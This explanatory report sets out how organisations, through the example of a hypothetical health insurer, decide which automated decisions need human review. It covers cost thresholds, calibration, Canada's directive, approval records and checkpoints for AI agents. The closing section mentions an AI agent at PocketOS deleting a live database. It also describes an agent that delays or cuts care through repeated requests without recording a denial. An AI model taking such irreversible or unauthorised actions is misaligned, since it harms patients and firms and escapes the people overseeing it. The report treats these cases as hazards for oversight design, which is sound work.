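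Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. They also show in simulations that deferring can make the whole process fairer and more accurate. For instance, if a doctor is biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

In the insurer's rule, this means using different values of *d* and *f* for different kinds of case. If general reviewers correct only 10% of wrong denials for rare genetic conditions, they prevent $80 of harm and cause $57.60, so the net benefit of $22.40 is less than the $60 they cost. The insurer could leave those denials to the software, but it may do better to hire a geneticist who charges $200 a file and corrects 60% of the errors, because that review is worth $222.40 after the fee.

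### When there are too few reviewers

An insurer may have more denials worth reviewing than its staff can read. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão et al., 2024) describes a way to assign cases to a team whose members each have a limited workload. The method estimates how likely each person is to get each case right, then divides up the whole batch to minimize the total cost of errors. In tests on financial fraud alerts, it cut that cost by an average of 8.4%.

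The nine fraud analysts in those tests were simulated, because large public datasets rarely record several people's decisions. The result is therefore better evidence for the method of assigning cases than for how real analysts would perform. Alves and colleagues also warn against training a model to specialise in the cases it will keep. Such a model does worst on the cases meant for analysts, so it would perform badly if it had to decide every case while they were away.

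Each review also makes later cases wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of sending a case to an expert. Suppose a day's delay costs each of the insurer's patients $40, and reviewing one more denial makes five others wait a day longer. The review then costs $260 instead of $60, and the threshold for *p* rises from 1.2% to 3.2%. If ten others have to wait, it rises to 5.2%. An average denial, with a 4% chance of being wrong, is therefore worth reviewing when the queue is short but not when it is long.

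The insurer should therefore raise the threshold when the backlog grows and lower it when the backlog shrinks. If the threshold stays high for months, the insurer probably has too few reviewers. At a threshold of 5.2%, it does not review some denials even though, with no queue, each review would be worth up to about $400 after the reviewer's pay.

### How much evidence a firm needs before it stops reviewing

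A firm that has just bought a system doesn't know *p*. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a method for measuring how much work such a firm can safely hand over to the system. People handle every case at first, and the system's answers are released without review only when there is enough evidence that they are good enough.

In this workflow, one AI model writes an answer and a second model scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. The firm can adjust the passing score and the number of attempts allowed. Before the system goes into use, experts judge a sample of the answers it would have released. For each combination of settings, the method calculates the probability of finding so few errors in the sample if the true error rate were at or above the firm's limit. It approves a combination only if that probability is very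 small, and it applies a stricter standard when it tests many combinations. The firm then uses the approved combination that releases the most answers.

Cho and Sun tested this on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with a 5% error limit and at least 90% confidence of staying within it. They used checked answers in place of the experts' judgments.

| Method | Questions answered without a person | Errors among released answers |
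|---|---|---|
| Calibrated with 1,000 judgments | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 5,000 judgments | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Score of at least 0.95 five times in a row, no expert judgments | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Perfect score three times in a row, no expert judgments | 1.3% | 0% |

The AI models were the same in every row. With 1,000 judgments, the method approved nothing in 27 of 30 trials, so people would have answered every question in those trials. The extra judgments supplied the evidence for using the system without improving the system itself. The answers in the third row broke the 5% limit, which is why a firm should not rely on one model's repeated confidence in another.

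Proving that a system is safe takes the most expert judgments when its error rate is only slightly below the limit. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, it took 600 judgments for a system five percentage points below the limit and 16,300 for a system one point below.

A simpler calculation gives the minimum number of denials the insurer must check. Before it stops reviewing one type of denial, it wants 90% confidence that *p* is below 1.2%. If it checks *n* denials and finds no errors, 0.988ⁿ must be at most 0.1, which requires about 190 denials. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 190 denials without an error only about 38% of the time, so the insurer would often have to check many more.

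This assumes that the checkers are always right, as Cho and Sun do when they take the experts' judgment as the standard. Checkers who miss half of the errors would need to review about 380 denials without finding one. The insurer should therefore use its best clinicians for these checks and give them more time than a routine review allows.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on *p*, and a system's estimate of *p* may be badly calibrated. If the software reports a 0.5% chance of error for a group of denials when the true figure is 4%, the insurer would skip the review and lose $282.40 a case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections if the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are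 Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice and that costs are usually unknown too.

An overconfident system can stay overconfident for a long time because, as Saketos and colleagues point out, a firm learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. A firm that trusts the system too soon stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method therefore assumes the worst about any confidence level with little evidence behind it, and sends more of those cases for review at first. Chow showed that a firm could calculate its error rate from how often the machine rejected cases, without checking any answers. Relying on that calculation is dangerous here, because an overconfident system rejects few cases and so looks accurate. An insurer can protect itself by reviewing a random sample of the denials that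 fall below its threshold.

The rule also treats each case separately, so it undervalues finding an error that many cases share. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, and all are correct except 200 caused by a coding fault. *p* is then 0.2%, far below the threshold, so the insurer would review none of them. If its reviewers read 1,000 at random and recognise the fault in half of the affected files they see, they have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. The sample costs about $120,000, including the cost of correct denials that reviewers wrongly overturn. Finding the fault could save $4 million if the insurer then corrects all 200 denials before the patients go without treatment. Sampling is little help if the reviewers make the same mistake as the software, as Michigan's investigators did when they averaged wages, because *d* for that fault is then close to zero.

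Averages are a poor guide to losses that could ruin a firm. Suppose each payment a firm makes has a one in ten million chance of an error costing $400 million. The expected loss is $40 per payment, so paying a reviewer $60 to check each one would not be worth the money, even if the reviewer caught every error. But a firm that makes a million payments a year has almost a 10% chance of such a loss each year, and it would not survive one if it had $300 million in capital. Its owners can lose no more than that $300 million, so they have too little reason to prevent the remaining $100 million in losses, which would fall on customers and creditors. Holding unusually large payments until a person approves them would be a better safeguard, because people would have to review only a few payments.

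Finally, the rule does not account for reasons other than accuracy to have a person make a decision. If a California insurer's software wrongly denied care on grounds of medical necessity in only 0.5% of cases, human review would cost $69.70 more per denial than it saved, using the figures above. State law would still require a clinician to decide, and legislators can reasonably choose to make insurers pay the extra cost of that requirement.

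## Mapping a workflow to find the decisions a person must keep

The cost rule applies to one kind of decision at a time, so an organisation first has to know which decisions its workflow contains. A map of the workflow provides that list, along with legal limits and lines of authority that the cost rule leaves out. Drawing the map takes eight steps:

1. List the decision points, including decisions about the system itself, such as where to set a cut-off.
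2. Mark the decisions that the law reserves for a person.
3. Find the commitment point of each decision.
4. Score the consequences of an error on severity, reversibility, reach, speed, concealment and contestability.
5. Ask what a reviewer could know that the system does not.
6. Place any review before the commitment point.
7. Name who has the authority to approve, overrule and stop.
8. Test whether the arrangement works.

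The list should come from system logs and from watching staff work, because official descriptions are often wrong. For example, most employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* wrongly described their recruitment tools as decision support.

The legal question comes before the scores because a low score cannot make an unlawful decision lawful. If the law leaves a decision open, the organisation can use the cost rule, and the result will depend heavily on what a reviewer could know. The Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. If a reviewer would have only the system's inputs, better data or a second system will probably help more than a person.

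The timing of a review also affects how the law classes a decision. A solely automated decision is still classed as solely automated if a person reviews it afterwards on request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this kind of review human intervention. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), advises organisations to record how much people are involved and at what stage.

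### Hazard analysis

To score the consequences of an error, an organisation has to know how each decision could go wrong. Engineers can work this out before an accident happens, using methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step can fail. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings.

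Multiplying the three ratings can give a minor failure the same priority as a grave one. Suppose the imaginary health insurer rates wrongly denying a cancer drug 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 144. A filing error that delays routine payments, rated 3, 8 and 6, also scores 144, even though the wrongful denial could lead to a death. In 2019 the car industry's main handbook on the method replaced the product with a table that puts severity first, and an organisation that borrows the method should do the same.

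System-theoretic process analysis, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, suits automated decisions better because it covers accidents in which nothing broke. The Robodebt software, for example, worked as its designers intended. The analyst takes each action a person or program can take and checks whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example: the insurer's denial notice |
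|---|---|
| It does not happen when it should | The insurer never sends a decision, so the patient has nothing to appeal |
| It happens when it should not | The insurer denies treatment that the patient needs |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The notice goes out before the doctor's missing records arrive |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The denial stays in force after the patient's condition gets worse |

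A test of the system's accuracy would usually count only denials of needed treatment. A clinician who reviews finished denials would also never see cases in which the insurer failed to send a decision.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government links the amount of human involvement to a score from a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Departments must complete it when they start to design an automated decision system and again before they put the system into use. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it.

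The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55. Questions about impact, including how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, account for 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

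The human involvement and approvals in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
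| III, high | 51–75% | The process must have specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head, its most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | As for level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at levels III and IV. It added requirements that people check the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and that departments record overrides and use them to find problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the testing of systems, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

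The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign each decision. Few other governments attach such specific duties to a risk score.

The scoring has weaknesses. Suppose a system gets 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls to about 81, or 48%. That moves it to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of those 62 points may be for consultation and privacy safeguards, which are worth having but do not make a wrong refusal easier to reverse.

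A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer than it is. Adding the points together can also hide a serious danger. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and none for anything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but the worst possible consequences for the people affected are not enough by themselves to require a human decision.

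### The Santander protocol

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol that a firm can use to decide whether to automate a role before committing to a system. The July 2026 protocol is research by staff at the Santander AI Lab, not the bank's official policy. A role goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails. Each of the last four gates produces a risk score between 0 and 1, and the role fails if the score is 0.70 or more.

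| Gate | What it measures | Outcome if the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Whether automation saves at least 15% | Preserve |
| 2. Tacit knowledge | How much unwritten expertise the firm would lose | Preserve |
| 3. Resilience | How badly the firm would cope if the system failed | Preserve |
| 4. Regulatory exposure | Effects on customers, legal requirements and the cost of bringing people back | Hybrid |
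| 5. Social capital | Damage to the trust of customers and staff | Augment |

"Preserve" means that a person keeps the role. "Hybrid" means that AI does the work and a person supervises, while "augment" means that AI assists and a person decides. If a role clears every gate, the outcome depends on a weighted average of its four risk scores. It is "automate" if the average is below 0.60 and "hybrid" otherwise. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks is therefore "hybrid", even though it clears every gate.

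In the paper's examples, the protocol automates invoice entry but preserves the job of responding first when a firm's computer systems break down. That job scores 0.82 on resilience because five automated systems depend on it and the firm has no manual backup.

The regulatory gate decides the case of a UK loan-approval role. Its score has three parts:

- Consequences score 1.0, the maximum, because the role affects customers directly, involves credit and uses sensitive data.
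- Jurisdiction scores 0.913, because three bodies audit the role, regulation requires human review, regulators have imposed sanctions in the past, and the formula multiplies UK scores by 1.1.
- Reversal scores 0.4, because bringing human oversight back would cost €200,000 and the scale stops at €500,000.

The weighted total is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.85, so the outcome is "hybrid".

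That result depends on a single answer, which assumes that regulation requires human review. But British data protection law now generally lets a lender use software alone to refuse loans, with safeguards. If only that answer changes to "no", the score falls to about 0.68 and the role passes the gate, so the calculation mostly reflects the legal advice the firm received.

The formula can also pass a role that the law reserves for a person. Suppose a California health insurer scores the job of denying care as medically unnecessary. The insurer has the same audits, sanctions, sensitive data and reversal cost as the British lender, and it correctly answers that the law requires human review. The job still scores only about 0.59, mainly because it involves no credit decisions, so it would pass the regulatory gate even though state law forbids software to make these denials. Even if the job failed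 the gate, the outcome would be "hybrid", with AI doing the work under supervision, whereas the law requires a clinician to decide.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that health care needs its own settings, and different weights could raise the score. But a legal prohibition should not depend on weights, and a yes-or-no question before the scoring would check for one.

The paper acknowledges several other limits. The weights and thresholds come from a consensus inside the lab, and the roles are stylised profiles. A study of past automation decisions has no results yet. Nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same inputs, some of which are matters of opinion, such as a 1-to-5 rating of the effect on staff morale. Three of the four main examples would keep their outcomes even if the thresholds rose by 14%, but this is not very reassuring because the inputs could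 easily be off by more than that.

The protocol can split a process into tasks, but many of its inputs, such as years of experience and the number of employees, describe a whole job. A loan officer's approvals and refusals would therefore get the same score. At the imaginary insurer, review was worth its cost for denials but not for approvals, so a single score would lead to the wrong answer for one of them.

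The gates for tacit knowledge and resilience are the protocol's best contribution. An insurer that automates every routine denial will eventually have no clinicians who have handled thousands of them, and it will need such people when the software fails or needs testing. Neither the cost rule nor Canada's questionnaire accounts for that loss.

### Who may release a decision

Once an organisation knows where it needs a person, it has to define what that person's approval does. Two proposals from 2026 take different approaches to this.

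*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) divides engineering work into units small enough that one kind of control suits the whole unit. Some units accept AI output that passes an automatic check, and others keep established software or exclude AI. Where a unit needs human judgment, only a recorded act by an identified, authorised person can release the result. The record must include the person's authority, what AI contributed, the evidence the person consulted and their reasons. If the organisation has not yet authorised anyone, AI stays out of that unit and the existing process continues.

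Tan tried this on 17 units of work in the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. A design program written by AI passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Later, the calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the result went to an engineer. An insurer could apply the same rule by sending a denial to a clinician whenever records are missing, even if the software gives it a high confidence score.

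Tan stresses that the guarantee is only procedural. The record proves who released a result, not that the result is right. A clinician who spends 1.2 seconds on each denial could still produce a complete set of records.

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) focuses on the period between approval and payment, when a bank might withdraw the AI agent's authority. Under the proposal, each approval applies to one act, for a fixed amount, on a particular version of the system. The bank checks the approval again at the commitment point and holds the payment if anything important has changed.

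A payment on hold needs a responsible employee, a deputy and a deadline. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior and the payment stays on hold.

Kurz and colleagues simulated 144 sequences of events. The bank should have blocked the payment in 123 of them. A program that relied on the earlier check released 23 of those 123 payments, and a program that checked again released none. Because the events were invented and the test included no language model or bank staff, it shows only that the rule works as designed, not that a bank could operate it.

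The insurer needs both a clinician's recorded decision and a fresh check at the commitment point, just before the system sends the notice. Suppose a clinician denies an operation on Monday, the patient's doctor sends a new scan on Tuesday, and the system is due to send the denial notice on Wednesday. The record of Monday's decision is complete, but it doesn't take the new scan into account. The fresh check would hold the notice until the clinician had seen the scan.

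Authority on paper also has to work in practice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes these measures:

- The job description states that reviewers may override the system.
- Reviewers can halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without risking reprisals.
- Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and does no other task while reviewing.
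- More than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and a written procedure settles disagreements.

For the last step of the map, the checklist adds three measures to the seeded errors described earlier. Reviewers should sometimes decide cases without the system's help, to show whether they are losing the skill. The organisation should audit a fixed share of its decision logs, for instance 10%, including favourable outcomes. It should also reconsider its oversight each time the system changes. If people often have to step in to prevent harm, the EDPS regards the system itself as unfit for use.

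### The insurer's map

The table applies the procedure to the imaginary health insurer, assuming it operates in California. It splits some of the six original decision points because approving and denying treatment need different controls.

| Decision | Does the law reserve it? | Commitment point | Main harm from an error | What a reviewer could add | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing records | Only if this delays care on grounds of medical necessity | The request goes out | Treatment starts late | Whether the doctor has already sent them | Software for the first request, a nurse for any other |
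| Treat an urgent request as standard | Possibly, for the same reason | The case joins the slower queue | The patient gets worse while waiting | How ill the patient is, from a call to the doctor | A nurse |
| Refuse because the patient has no cover | No | The notice goes out | An insured patient goes without care | Whether the system has confused two members | Software, with sample checks and an appeal to a clerk |
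| Approve treatment | No | The notice goes out | Wasted money or, rarely, unsafe treatment | Usually little | Software, except that a pharmacist reviews risky drug combinations |
| Deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary | Yes | The notice goes out | Lasting injury or death | Facts that the request left out | A clinician |
| Send the notice | No | The same moment | The notice is out of date or gives the wrong reasons | Little, if the wording is standard | Software, after checking that the decision is still current |
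| Uphold a medical denial on appeal | Yes | The result goes out | The patient gives up | New evidence from the patient | A clinician who did not make the first decision |
| Change the guidelines or a cut-off | No | The new version goes live | The same error in thousands of cases | Whether the change fits medical practice and the law | The medical director, after a test |
| Restart the system after a halt | No | The restart | The fault continues | Whether anyone has fixed the cause | The medical director, though any reviewer may halt it |

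Changing the guidelines may do the most harm, though it was not among the six decision points because it happens outside any patient's case. If a new cut-off raises the share of denials that are wrong from 4% to 5%, it adds 1,000 errors to every 100,000 denials. Even if clinicians caught half of these, 500 more patients would wrongly go without treatment. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at this kind of decision, when officials chose to rely on averaged income.

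The insurer can test the map on its own past mistakes by identifying who in the table would have had a chance to catch each one. If nobody would have, the map has a gap. Gaps are most likely where one decision relies on another. For example, a clinician may assume the software has matched the medical records to the right patient, while the software's designers assume the clinician will notice if it has not. Tan therefore requires evidence that the units together cover the whole task, and warns that sound controls on each unit do not guarantee a sound workflow.

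### How an AI agent changes the map

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the insurer cannot list them all in advance. The insurer can instead list every action the agent's tools and credentials allow. At PocketOS, such a list would have shown that the agent could delete the live database.

Restricting an agent's access is necessary, but as Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a firm can limit which resources an agent can reach without settling what authority it acts under. For example, an agent that can write to patients to arrange appointments can use the same access to tell them that the insurer will not pay.

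Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. In it, IMDA tells organisations to define significant checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Fintech News Singapore gives payments as an example. IMDA also calls for regular audits of whether human oversight still works, because automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

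Singapore's agentic AI framework emphasizes irreversible actions, which is a more useful guide to where a person is needed than the complexity of the task. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, human involvement should also rise with complexity, but complexity is a poor guide on its own. Deleting PocketOS's database took one simple command, while drafting a long summary of a patient's history is complex but harmless if a clinician checks it before anyone relies on it.

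Checkpoints for individual actions can still miss the combined effect of those actions. Suppose the insurer's agent may ask doctors for records but may not deny care. A patient needs an operation within two weeks. The agent asks for a scan, then a specialist's letter, then a more recent scan, and each request takes a week to answer. The agent has not denied care, and each request may look reasonable in the log, but together the requests have delayed the operation past its deadline. Under California law, only a clinician may decide to delay care on grounds of medical necessity.

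Payments can add up in the same way. In one of Kurz and colleagues' examples, two payments of 40 units are each under a cap of 70, but together they come to 80. They solve this by deducting each payment from a shared limit as the bank commits to it, so the second payment no longer fits.

The insurer could send a case to a clinician once an agent's requests have delayed it by a total of seven days. If several agents work on the case, their delays must count toward the same limit, or each agent could stay within its own limit while the patient waits for weeks. The insurer could also compare what the patient has received with what the doctor originally requested. If a doctor requests 12 physiotherapy sessions and the agent approves four, then two more, then closes the case, the comparison would show that the agent cut the treatment in half, even if it never recorded a reduction.

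Such limits cover only the effects that somebody thought to measure. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a more general warning, which they call automation debt, based on the share of a process that software handles alone, weighted by the time each task takes. The warning appears at 80% or more, unless regulation requires a person somewhere in the process. That exception is too broad, because the law requires a clinician in the insurer's process. The warning would therefore never appear there, even if the agent's requests for records kept most difficult cases from reaching the clinician.

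Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 50 actions on each request, and each action has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. That is about four times the 1.2% error rate at which reviewing a denial became worthwhile, even though the risk from each action is far below that rate. If the mistakes are as costly as wrong denials, the insurer should review the finished case instead of judging each action separately.

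Kurz and colleagues allow monitoring to replace a person's approval only when there is enough time to detect a problem, notify someone, assess it and stop the agent's action before it becomes final. If these steps take the insurer one, two, five and one minutes, the total of nine minutes is quick enough when the system holds every outgoing notice for an hour. But PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. An agent that can act that fast needs either a built-in delay or a person's approval beforehand.

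The insurer also has to redraw the map whenever it gives the agent a new tool. If the agent gains access to the pharmacy's system, for instance, it could cut off a patient's drug without sending a denial notice.
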